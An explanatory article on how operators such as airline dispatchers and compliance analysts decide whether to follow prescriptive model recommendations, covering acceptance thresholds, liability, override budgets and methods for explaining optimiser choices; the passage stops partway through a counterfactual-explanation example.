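# Trust in automated recommendations: how operators use prescriptive models in flight planning, compliance checks and other regulated work

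## What a prescriptive model is, and who answers for acting on its advice

A prescriptive model is a computer model that recommends an action. Airlines use them to propose routes (Alaska Airlines uses a program called Flyways), and banks use them to propose what to do about a suspicious payment. In regulated work the recommendation usually goes to a named person, the operator, who decides whether to act on it and answers for the result. Researchers who study trust in automated recommendations ask when operators take or refuse the advice, whether they are right to, and whether explanations or rules about responsibility improve their choices. The subject draws on law, on human factors (the study of how people work with machines), and on operations research, which supplies the models.

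Analysts usually sort models into three kinds. A descriptive model summarises what has happened, such as last month's average fuel burn on a route. A predictive model estimates what is or will be the case, such as where a storm will be in two hours. A prescriptive model compares options against an objective and constraints, and recommends one. The line between prediction and prescription becomes fairly clear once one writes the prescriptive model out, though some critics find it vague.

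### From a forecast to a recommendation

In its simplest form the model solves this problem:

minimise c(x) over all x in X, subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≤ 0

Here x is an action, X is the set of available actions, c(x) is the cost of taking action x, and each g expresses a limit the action must respect. The function c is the objective, and someone had to choose both it and the limits.

Forecasts enter as numbers in c or g. According to *Integrated Optimization of Predictive and Prescriptive Tasks* (2021), a prescriptive model used under uncertainty needs estimates from a predictive model.

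An accurate forecast can still lead to a poor decision. In *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, Bertsimas and Kallus (2014) say that a model with information w about an unknown quantity Y should choose the decision x that minimises E[c(x; Y) | w], the average cost over all the outcomes that remain possible given w. A common shortcut is to treat the single best forecast of Y as fact. Bertsimas and Kallus tested this shortcut on a simulated shipping problem, in which a firm stocks five warehouses before it knows the demand at twelve locations and pays extra for last-minute production. However much data the firm collected, the shortcut's cost stayed above the optimum because it ignored the uncertainty that remained after the forecast. Methods that weighted past cases by how similar they were to the present one approached the optimum.

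For the operator, a recommendation is harder to check than a forecast. If a program predicts a storm over one town and it hits another, the error is clear by evening. A recommendation also contains an objective, some limits and a trade-off between them, and no event can show that these were the right ones. The operator also doesn't see what would have happened under the rejected option. Bertsimas and Kallus face the same problem in their data. When a decision affects the outcome, as price affects demand, the records show demand only at the prices the firm charged. A dispatcher who overrides a route (chooses something other than the recommended action) and has an uneventful flight does not learn how the recommended route would have gone. The airline can later use the actual winds to estimate how much fuel the recommended route would have burned, but that estimate also comes from a model.

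### Three routes around a storm

In an example with invented figures, a flight's direct route runs close to a thunderstorm. The planning program has three candidate routes, and the airline requires flights to stay at least 20 nautical miles from any storm.

| Route | Fuel burn (lb) | Closest distance to storm (nautical miles) | Meets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 18,000 | 5 | No |
| Near-north | 18,400 | 22 | Yes |
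| Far-north | 18,900 | 45 | Yes |

The model minimizes fuel burn, c(x), subject to one constraint, 20 − d(x) ≤ 0, where d(x) is the route's closest distance to the storm. The direct route burns the least fuel but violates the constraint. Near-north burns 500 lb less than far-north, so the model recommends near-north.

The distances in the table are forecasts. A thunderstorm cell typically lasts about 30 minutes, according to *Thunderstorms*, a chapter in the weather handbook of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). New cells replace old ones, so the storm as a whole can move in a different direction from its cells. Even the storm's present position is uncertain. The FAA warns in *Safety of Flight*, a chapter of guidance for pilots, that radar images sent to the cockpit may show weather 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicates. The fuel figures are also predictions, since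 they depend on the winds.

The recommendation starts from a rule that routes must stay at least 20 miles from any storm. The FAA advises pilots to keep that distance from thunderstorms that are severe or give an intense radar echo. It expects severe turbulence up to 20 miles from severe storms but only up to about 10 miles from lesser ones, so an airline that applies the 20-mile minimum to every storm is choosing to go beyond the FAA's advice. In this example, a 10-mile minimum would not change the recommendation, because near-north would still use the least fuel of the routes allowed. A 25-mile minimum would change it to far-north, which uses 500 lb more fuel.

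The form of the rule also affects the recommendation. Suppose the designer keeps the same forecast but replaces the minimum with a fixed credit, in pounds of fuel, for each mile of clearance. The program recommends the direct route if the credit is below 22.5 lb per mile and far-north if it is above. It never recommends near-north, whatever the credit. Moving from direct to near-north takes about 23.5 lb of extra fuel for each mile of clearance gained, while going on to far-north takes only about 21.7 lb per mile, so any credit large enough to justify leaving the direct route also justifies going all the way to far-north.

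Near-north also has only two miles to spare. If there is a one-in-four chance that the storm will drift three miles towards it, a program that uses only the single best forecast will still recommend near-north, while one that requires a 90% chance of 20 miles of clearance will recommend far-north. A dispatcher who sees only "22 miles" on the display cannot tell which kind of program produced the advice.

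### Who answers for the flight

At a US scheduled airline, the recommendation goes to an aircraft dispatcher, who plans flights and follows them from an operations centre on the ground. Akhtar writes in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers* that one dispatcher may follow ten to twenty flights at once and must keep reassessing the weather, fuel, alternate airports and airspace restrictions for each. Akhtar, a licensed dispatcher in Doha, bases the figure on working experience, not a survey.

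Planning software has been taking over parts of this work. In Aviation Week's *From Reactive to Predictive*, Zoran Savic of the software vendor Flightscape describes a move from manual weather checks to automatic alerts, and now to programs that recommend several solutions for the dispatcher to choose from. Savic insists that the dispatcher stays in control, as a vendor would be expected to. But according to the interview, airlines judge success by the number of flights planned per dispatcher per shift and the number of clicks needed to dispatch a flight. Both measures reward speed, and accepting a recommendation is usually faster than working out an alternative.

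The airline, the captain and the dispatcher remain responsible for a flight when software recommends the plan. US federal regulations make the airline responsible for operational control (14 CFR 121.533, in eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*). The captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for preflight planning, delays and the dispatch release, the document that authorises the flight. The dispatcher must also monitor the flight, and must cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely as planned. Under eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release*, they may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. A dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority to dispatch.

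The captain and dispatcher must therefore both accept a recommended route before departure, and either can stop it by objecting on safety grounds. According to the FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), this is meant to minimise decision errors by making them coordinate closely. The same guidance bars business objectives from overriding their safety concerns. Saving fuel is a business objective, so in a program built for that purpose, safety concerns have to enter through the constraints or through the people who sign. However, if the captain and dispatcher both start from the same recommendation, their judgements may not be independent, and they may both miss the same fault in it.

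The captain's authority grows once the aircraft is flying. The captain and dispatcher must still agree on any change that amends the release. But according to a legal interpretation from the FAA (2010), the dispatcher may not overrule the captain in an emergency. The dispatcher may declare an emergency alone only when unable to reach the captain.

### Compliance checks, and how binding the advice is

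A compliance check at a bank works similarly. A rule (such as one that flags any cash deposit above a set amount) or a statistical score raises an alert. The system then recommends an action, such as closing the alert, asking the customer for documents or escalating the case, and an analyst reviews the file and signs. The score predicts how likely the payment is to be illicit. The alert threshold and the recommended action are prescriptive, because choosing them means weighing the harm of missing an offence against the harm of investigating an innocent customer.

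This trade-off is harder to manage when offences are rare. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is illicit, and that the score flags 90% of illicit payments and 5% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 illicit ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so fewer than two alerts in a hundred are real. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation. They observed that designers often balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the condition is. An analyst who closes nearly every alert may be responding sensibly to such a system, but will still close some that are real.

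Operators also differ in how free they are to refuse. A dispatcher may decline a suggested route, and nothing happens until someone acts. Pilots must follow a collision-avoidance advisory at once unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft, under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. Other systems act by themselves unless a person vetoes the action in time. An acceptance rate of 95% would mean something different in each of these settings. Under a veto system, most of the accepted actions could be ones that nobody looked at, a possibility that laws on AI oversight need to address. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far, based on the view that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

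### Trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

Acceptance means carrying out the recommended action, a behaviour that a computer log can record. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill all affect whether trust leads to acceptance. A dispatcher with fifteen other flights to watch may accept a route from a program they distrust. Another may trust the program but override it because the captain objects.

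Neither trust nor acceptance is good in itself. Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean its neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is the paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" to mean designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad decision may result from an earlier one by a designer or manager.

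Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. They also define resolution, which is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability, and specificity, which is how far trust attaches to a particular function or part of the system. For example, a dispatcher might reasonably trust a program's fuel figures but doubt its storm distances.

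Appropriate reliance means accepting each recommendation that is better than one's own choice and overriding each one that is worse. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are better than what the dispatcher would have chosen and 20 are worse. A dispatcher who accepts all 100 makes 20 mistakes. One who accepts 80 at random will, on average, reject 16 good recommendations and accept 16 bad ones, which makes 32 mistakes, even though the acceptance rate equals the share of good recommendations. A third dispatcher accepts only the 80 better recommendations and makes no mistakes. The second and third dispatchers have the same acceptance rate in the log, so a researcher can tell them apart only by knowing which recommendations were better. For a route that nobody flew, that knowledge has to come from a simulation, a later reconstruction or an experiment designed with the answer known in advance.

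## When an operator should follow a recommendation: the formal models

When deciding, an operator can rarely know whether a recommendation is better than the alternative. Theorists therefore start with the operator's estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong in that case, combine it with the loss from each possible mistake, and work out which choice has the lower average loss. Later models add information the operator has but the program lacks, blame for failure, limits on how often the operator may refuse advice, and plans that people follow only in part.

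### The acceptance threshold

Let p be the operator's probability that the advice is unsuitable here. Following unsuitable advice loses F, and overriding suitable advice loses O. A correct decision loses nothing. The expected loss is then pF from following and (1 − p)O from overriding, so following is better when

pF < (1 − p)O, or equivalently p < O/(O + F).

Suppose needlessly rejecting a route wastes $400 in fuel and time, while accepting a route that a storm then closes costs $20,000 for a diversion. Accepting has the lower expected cost only if the chance of closure is below 400/20,400, or about 2%, so the dispatcher should accept only when at least 98% sure that the route is suitable.

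Suppose that 5% of the program's routes are unsuitable and the dispatcher can't tell which. Accepting them all costs an average of $1,000 per flight, and overriding them all costs $380. The dispatcher should override every time, because the program's rare errors cost more than all the needless detours. The acceptance rate will then be zero, even though the program is right 95% of the time. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice known to be better on average, so this dispatcher isn't showing it. Laboratory experiments have found such aversion, but a low acceptance rate can't establish it unless the losses from accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice are also known. The same arithmetic favours compliance when rejecting good advice causes the larger loss, as with a collision warning. If those two losses were swapped in this example, the operator should comply unless at least 98% sure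 that the advice is wrong.

The operator may also be able to check the recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. A check that always gives the right answer is worth at most the smaller of pF and (1 − p)O. This limit is $200 when p is 1% and peaks at about $392 when p is at the threshold. A busy dispatcher may get more value from spending the time on other work.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses the same threshold for a judge deciding whether to release a defendant. The rule assumes two options, known losses and an operator who cares only about the average loss. Researchers could test it by asking operators for p before they choose, then varying O and F to see whether the switching point moves as the formula predicts.

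Estimating p is harder. The dispatcher who initially believes that 5% of routes are unsuitable overrides them all, and may never find out that the true figure is 1%. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker sees how well the machine performed only after choosing to act, for example by taking a biopsy. Even a fully rational person may then fail to learn how good the machine is and continue to overrule it some of the time.

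### Information that the program lacks

The 5% figure is an average, and a dispatcher who can tell which routes are unsuitable can do much better. Suppose the dispatcher calls airports and identifies four of the five unsuitable routes in every hundred, with no false alarms, and overrides those four. Only one of the other 96 is unsuitable, so p is about 1% and the dispatcher should accept them. The average loss falls to $200 per flight, compared with $1,000 for the program alone and $380 for blanket refusal.

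Combining two sources helps most when they draw on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise the chance to 83.1%.

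People who know how the two sources are related can't lose on average by seeing the advice, because they can always ignore it. But people who count shared evidence twice can make worse decisions with the advice than without it. For example, a dispatcher puts the odds that a route is unsuitable at 1 to 9 before looking at the radar. The radar image is three times as likely if the route is suitable, so the odds fall to 1 to 27, or p = 3.6%, and the dispatcher should override. Then the program recommends the route based on the same image. If the dispatcher treats this as new evidence of equal strength, the odds fall by another factor of three, to p = 1.2%, and the dispatcher accepts. At the correct probability of 3.6%, accepting has an expected loss of $714, compared with $386 for overriding.

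Amin and colleagues measure overlap by λ, the share of the program's evidence that the person already has. They measure the strength of each source by its precision, the inverse of its variance. It follows from their equations that advice makes a double-counting person worse off when

τ_A < (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H),

where τ_A is the precision of the advice, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ₀ that of their background knowledge. The advice can do harm only if the person already has more than half of the evidence behind it. At an overlap of 75%, it does harm whenever it is less than half as precise as what the person already knows. Making the program more accurate eventually removes the harm in such a case, but if people's habits stay the same, the program alone eventually outperforms the person using it.

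Some evidence suggests that experts make this mistake. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists ignored the correlation between the AI's predictions and their own information, and also gave the AI too little weight. They concluded that unless radiologists could correct these errors, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

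Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, study a simpler error. They propose that people average their own estimate with the program's, using the same weight whether or not they know anything special about the case. Suppose a program forecasts a 20-minute delay and a dispatcher, on a hunch, thinks 40. An equal-weight average gives 30, when 20 was the better forecast. The next day the program again forecasts 20 minutes, but the dispatcher has learned of a runway closure that will add 40 more. The dispatcher correctly estimates 60, but averaging gives 40. The dispatcher relies on the program too little on the first day and too much on the second. A better method is to start from the program's figure and adjust it only for information the program lacks.

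In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's using a fixed weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked, cut the error by 25%. In a third, steering them away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's predictions only for their private information cut the error by 34%.

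These were numerical forecasts, and many operational choices can't be averaged. For example, the midpoint between a route north of a storm and a route south of it goes through the storm. The closest a dispatcher can come to averaging is to refuse a fixed share of recommendations, regardless of what they know about each one. To detect that, researchers need a record of what the operator knew, which a log of acceptances doesn't contain. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) addresses this problem in college advising by examining whether advisers in a working system use information that its algorithm lacks.

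### Blame for failing with the advice or against it

So far the operator has cared only about the organisation's losses. In practice an operator may also face an audit, a reprimand or a lawsuit, and the penalty may depend on what the program recommended. Let W be the operator's personal penalty for failing with the advice, and V the penalty for failing against it. The operator now follows when

p < (O + V)/(O + V + F + W).

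With the dispatcher's losses of $400 and $20,000, the threshold moves as follows.

| Penalty for failing with the advice (W) | Penalty for failing against it (V) | Accept if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 2.0% |
| $0 | $2,000 | 10.7% |
| $20,000 | $0 | 1.0% |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 33.8% |
| $20,000 | $400 | 2.0% |

Even a modest penalty for needless overrides makes the dispatcher accept routes with a 5% chance of being unsuitable, which costs the airline $1,000 per flight instead of $380. If the airline punishes every wrong call equally, as in the fourth row, dispatchers will accept routes with a one-in-three chance of being unsuitable, even though the airline may believe it is being neutral. With the penalties added, a needless override costs the dispatcher about half as much as a diversion ($20,400 against $40,000), although it costs the airline only a fiftieth as much. The threshold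 stays the same only if the penalties are in the same ratio as the losses, as in the last row.

McLaughlin and Spiess analyse the case where the extra penalty falls only on errors made against the advice. Such a penalty may arise because institutions scrutinise people who deviate, or because people treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more keenly. In the table, the program recommends the shorter route, and the penalty makes the dispatcher more willing to take it. If the program recommends the longer route, the penalty makes the dispatcher more cautious. Without it, the dispatcher takes the shorter route if the chance of a diversion is below 2%. An extra $20,000 penalty for a diversion on a route that the program advised against lowers that threshold to 1%.

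Either way, the operator relies less on private information, and McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is then worse than none. They suggest that the designer reduce how often the program issues a recommendation that people follow too readily, and have it give none when it is unsure. Both remedies require the designer to know how strong the penalties are. Operators may also follow advice simply because they believe it, so a test of this account must change the penalty while holding the information constant. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright (2023), which isolates the effect of the recommendation itself in bail decisions and finds that it changes how judges weigh risks.

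### Shared liability

Recent models of medical liability ask what happens when the law or a contract decides how much of the loss the operator bears. In Xiao (2026), *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, a doctor either confirms the AI's diagnosis quickly, with 90% accuracy, or makes an independent one, with 95% accuracy and more effort. The doctor chooses the independent diagnosis if their share of the liability exceeds

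effort saved / (loss per error × accuracy gap).

Xiao sets the effort saved at 60 and the loss at 2,000, which gives a threshold of 60/(2,000 × 0.05), or 60%. The platform that employs the doctors does best by giving them a 40% share, so they keep confirming the AI's diagnoses.

Xiao picked these values to illustrate both kinds of behaviour, and the threshold depends on whether errors are counted per case or per hour. The doctors earn a wage per unit of time, but in the formula they are charged for the errors in a single case. A doctor who confirms diagnoses sees twelve patients an hour instead of six, and makes 1.2 errors an hour instead of 0.3. If errors and effort costs are both counted per hour, the threshold drops to about 3%, and a 40% share would be more than enough to make the doctors diagnose independently.

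Physicians may also respond to liability by not consulting the program. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, consider a physician who is liable for following wrong advice when the patient belongs to a group for which the program is less accurate. The physician chooses between two treatments and consults the program only when unsure which is right. If the program is 80% accurate and the net cost of consulting it is a tenth of the benefit of correct treatment, a physician without liability consults it when the first treatment has between a 30% and a 70% chance of being right. If the expected penalty for following a wrong recommendation is half that benefit, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%.

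Luan and colleagues assume that these chances are spread evenly across cases, so the physician in this example consults the program half as often. The physician still follows the program after every consultation, because paying to consult it and then ignoring it would be pointless. A researcher who looked only at acceptance rates would therefore find no effect of liability. As liability rises further, the developer starts to invest in accuracy for the disadvantaged group, and use of the program recovers.

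An advice provider may have its own stake in whether anyone checks the advice. In Yang (2025), *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, an algorithm provider and a human decision maker share the losses, and the human can pay to review a case. The provider takes into account whether its advice will trigger a review when designing it, and may give the same advice in cases that call for opposite actions. The two together can then do worse than the better of them would alone, even though neither is biased. Shifting liability towards the human reduces this distortion.

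So making operators more liable can lead to more careful work, less use of the program or better-designed advice, depending on which responses the model allows. A dispatcher who has to use the airline's planning program is more like the doctor in Xiao's model than the one in Luan and colleagues' model. All three results are theoretical. A test would compare employers before and after a change in liability, and would have to measure use, acceptance and checking time separately.

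### Rationed overrides

An operator may also accept advice they believe is worse than their own choice because they can refuse only so often. A manager may question anyone who overrides a lot, or the alternative to the recommended option may be scarce. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, the caseworker sees how much an override would gain and should use one only if that gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later.

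With one override and two periods left, the value of saving the override is the expected gain in the last period. If half of all cases offer no gain and the rest offer $1,000 on average, that value is $500. An operator who could gain $400 by overriding now should therefore follow the inferior advice and wait. It is better to save overrides for rare cases when most gains are small but a few are enormous, and to use them early when gains are all similar. Multiplying every gain by the same factor does not change these decisions, because the value of waiting rises in proportion.

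Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers made more overrides in favour of a type of housing when people had recently left it and freed places. Override rates were also highest on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. This timing fits a caseworker who uses up a budget early, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. They also had to infer the standard policy from the caseworkers' decisions, so an "override" is a departure from a reconstructed rule. Imposing or lifting an explicit cap on overrides would be a stronger test. If the model is right, a cap should eliminate the overrides with the smallest gains first.

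### When people follow only part of a plan

The designer of a program faces a related problem when a recommendation has several steps. Suppose plan A is worth 100 if the operator carries out its second step and 20 if not, while plan B is worth 80 regardless. If the chance that the operator carries out the second step is θ, plan A is worth

100θ + 20(1 − θ) = 20 + 80θ,

which exceeds 80 only when θ is above 75%. At 60% adherence, plan A is worth 68. It is still the best plan, but the program should recommend plan B.

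Grand-Clément and Pauphilet develop this idea for long sequences of decisions. At each step, the person follows the program with probability θ and otherwise does what they have always done. Most optimisers are designed as if θ were 1. When people follow the advice only some of the time, the program can lead them into a situation their habits never prepared them for. In one example, a new path is slightly better than the old one if people follow the advice throughout, but halfway along it their usual choice leads to a permanent loss. Full adherence earns 0.55 and the old practice earns 0.50. People who follow the advice 90% of the time earn about 0.46, less than if they had kept to the old practice, and those who follow it about half the time earn only 0.27. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that such a shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

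They propose computing a recommendation that accounts for θ, the chance that the person follows it, and for the person's usual practice. If the designer knows both, the resulting advice never does worse on average than the usual practice. It is also the best protection against a person who deviates at the most damaging moments, as long as the chance of adherence never falls below θ. In a simulated machine-repair problem where the workers' habit was never to repair, ignoring partial adherence lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return, though the adjustment was unnecessary when adherence was 88% or more. With a more sensible habit, the loss was at most about 4%.

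In other situations, the designer can ignore adherence. If each decision is independent, as when a bank analyst closes unrelated alerts, refusing one recommendation doesn't affect the next case, so the program should recommend the best action each time. The same holds if some people follow the whole plan and the rest ignore all of it, since nobody ends up in a bad position from following only part of it.

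A single value of θ describes people only crudely. Mahmood, Lu and Yin start from the observation that people accept advice more often when they are unsure of their own judgement, and train a model to give those cases more weight. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) estimates the chance that a particular person will accept a recommendation that contradicts their own view, and uses that estimate to decide whether to offer advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also extend their framework to adherence that varies with the situation.

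A more serious difficulty is that their basic model treats an override as a return to habit, while in the models of private information it may be a response to something missing from the program's data. Dispatchers who skip the second step of plan A may have noticed that the storm has moved. In that case the figure of 20 is wrong, because it was calculated as if skipping the step were a mistake, and replacing plan A with plan B could mean giving up a good plan. Dispatchers who would have carried out plan A in full also get a worse plan, and may never learn that the program had a better one. An airline could test whether skipping the step is a mistake by assigning the two plans at random to similar flights and recording whether the crew took the second step, what they knew at the time and how the flight turned out.

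## How an optimiser's recommendation can be explained

An operator who knew why a program chose near-north could better estimate p, the chance that the advice is wrong. But developers built most explanation software for predictions, and it can mislead people when used to explain a choice between actions. Operations researchers have other methods, which compare the recommended action with the alternatives or show which constraints limited the program's choice.

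### Explaining a forecast and explaining a choice

Two popular tools, SHAP and LIME, give each input a weight for its influence on a prediction. SHAP averages the effect of adding an input over the orders in which the inputs could be added. LIME makes many small changes to the inputs and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

Suppose a strong headwind adds 600 lb to the fuel burn on all three routes around the storm. SHAP could rank the wind as the main influence on near-north's fuel figure, but the wind does not affect the choice, because near-north still burns 500 lb less than far-north. A radar reading that puts the storm three miles nearer changes the forecast much less, but it cuts near-north's clearance from 22 miles to 19, which switches the recommendation to far-north.

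Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give a similar example from lending. Weights may show that income and loan amount mattered most when a bank refused a loan, but not whether changing one or even both would have led the bank to approve it.

*Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) keeps SHAP's arithmetic but applies it to the value of the decision. The method replaces some inputs with typical values, reruns both the forecast and the optimiser, and credits each input with the resulting gain or loss. The headwind would get no credit. An analyst can value the decisions using the program's own forecast or, later, what actually happened. The program should probably rely less on an input that looks helpful on the first measure but harmful on the second.

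Applying LIME directly to an optimiser creates another problem, because the best choice can jump when an input changes slightly. Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, use this example:

maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to 4x₁ + 4.1x₂ ≤ 10, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0

The best solution is x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = 0. If the coefficient 4.1 fell below 4, the best solution would switch to using only x₂. To explain the solution, Otto and colleagues fitted a separate straight line to each variable as the coefficient varied. At 4.1 the lines give x₁ ≈ 0.45 and x₂ ≈ 2.42, a combination that exceeds the limit of 10 by 17%, so the program could never have recommended it.

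Their remedy penalises explanations that break the limits or misstate the total. On a shortest-path problem, it reduced their measure of broken limits from 55 to 21 with almost no loss of accuracy. On a harder vehicle-routing problem, the same measure fell only from 803 to 780.

### Limits and shadow prices

Solving a linear program also yields a shadow price for each limit, which is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would rise if the limit became tighter. In the Texas grid operator ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2024), a power line's shadow price is the extra cost of running the grid if the line's limit falls by one megawatt. A limit is binding if the solution reaches it, and a limit that isn't binding has a shadow price of zero.

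If the flight could pass the storm at any distance, with fuel rising steadily from 18,000 lb at 5 miles to 18,400 lb at 22 miles, the program would choose exactly the 20-mile minimum and burn about 18,353 lb. Relaxing the minimum by one mile would save 23.5 lb. The dispatcher would learn that the storm rule determined the route and could check whether it was the right rule. If the storm isn't severe and a 10-mile minimum would do, the saving would be about 235 lb. Likewise, a high shadow price on a closed block of airspace would be a reason to check that the airspace is still closed.

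With only three routes to choose from, the fuel cost changes in steps.

| Minimum distance from storm (nautical miles) | Recommended route | Fuel burn (lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Direct | 18,000 |
| Over 5, up to 22 | Near-north | 18,400 |
| Over 22, up to 45 | Far-north | 18,900 |
| Over 45 | None | n/a |

At 20 miles, moving the minimum one mile either way changes nothing, so a one-mile test gives a shadow price of zero. Yet the minimum is the only reason the program rejected the direct route. A dispatcher who concluded from the zero that the rule was irrelevant would be wrong, and would learn more from the whole table. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system that does not give shadow prices when a model contains whole-number choices, and instead asks the user to name a specific change to test.

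Shadow prices can mislead even when the choices are continuous. Suppose the storm rule and an airspace boundary both keep the flight exactly 20 miles from the storm. Relaxing either one alone saves nothing, but a solver may give one a shadow price of 23.5 lb and the other zero. Jansen, de Jong and colleagues (1997), in *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming*, warn of problems with the output of standard software and propose a more complete analysis.

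### Asking "why not the far-north route?"

People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 participants computer-generated plans and collected 168 questions. About 90% were about why the plan did one thing rather than another.

A program can answer this kind of question with a contrastive explanation, which it produces by solving the problem again with the alternative as a requirement. To explain why it didn't choose far-north, the program adds the constraint "route = far-north", finds that the best total is now 18,900 lb, and reports a difference of 500 lb. That difference is the fuel part of O, the loss from overriding good advice, which the dispatcher needs for the acceptance threshold. The comparison can also reveal bad data about the rejected route. A dispatcher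 who has just heard of a tailwind on far-north might expect a difference of 100 lb, and would have reason to ask which winds the program used.

The result depends on how the program translates the question. To answer "why near-north?", it would forbid near-north and find the next best route. If there are only three routes, this also leads to far-north. If there are thousands, the next best might be a nearly identical path that burns 5 lb more fuel, and the dispatcher would learn very little from it.

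Forcing the direct route leaves no solution. The program can then look for an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one were dropped. Here the set is "fly direct" and "stay 20 miles from the storm", because the direct route is forecast to pass 5 miles from it. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to alternatives that are allowed but worse, by adding a requirement that the alternative be at least as good as the recommendation. For the far-north route, the conflict is then between flying that route and burning no more than 18,400 lb of fuel. If there is no conflict, the alternative is just as good as the recommendation. On standard project-scheduling problems, finding the conflict took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve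 the original problem.

A problem may contain several such conflicts, but solvers typically return only one. If the direct route crosses both a storm and closed airspace, the solver may return only the storm conflict. The dispatcher could then wait for the storm to clear and find the route still unavailable.

### The smallest change that would alter the advice

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would make another option best. For example, the far-north route would become the best if its fuel burn fell by more than 500 lb, if the storm came more than 2 miles closer to the near-north route, or if the airline raised its minimum distance from storms above 22 miles. To say which of these changes is smallest, someone has to choose a scale that compares pounds with miles.

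Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, work out the method for linear programs of the form

minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, x ≥ 0,

where c holds the costs, and A and b define the limits. Let ĉ, Â and b̂ be today's values, H the changes that are possible, and D the solutions that the person asking would like to see. The explanation is the solution to a second problem:

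minimise δ((c, A, b), (ĉ, Â, b̂)) subject to (c, A, b) ∈ H, x ∈ D, and x optimal for (c, A, b),

where δ measures the size of the change. The last condition contains an optimisation problem of its own. Kurtz and colleagues replace it with the requirements that x respect the limits and that some y ≥ 0 satisfy Aᵀy ≤ c and cᵀx ≤ bᵀy. The entries of y act as shadow prices. Any y that satisfies Aᵀy ≤ c proves that no solution can cost less than bᵀy, so an x that costs no more than bᵀy must be optimal. The new problem is still hard, because it multiplies unknowns together.

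This is the weak version, which requires only that the desired option be one of the optimal solutions. If far-north's fuel burn fell by exactly 500 lb, the two routes would tie and the program might still recommend near-north. The strong version requires every optimal solution to be one that the person wants. The relative version requires only that the desired option's objective value, here fuel burn, be at most α times the current best. With α = 1.02, far-north's fuel burn would need to fall by only 132 lb, to 18,768 lb.

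A small food-purchasing problem shows how much the versions can differ. Under the cheapest plan, the buyer would purchase only wheat, all from one supplier, for 5,250. A second supplier wanted to know what price cuts would lead the buyer to take at least 100 g of its beans and 250 g of its rice.

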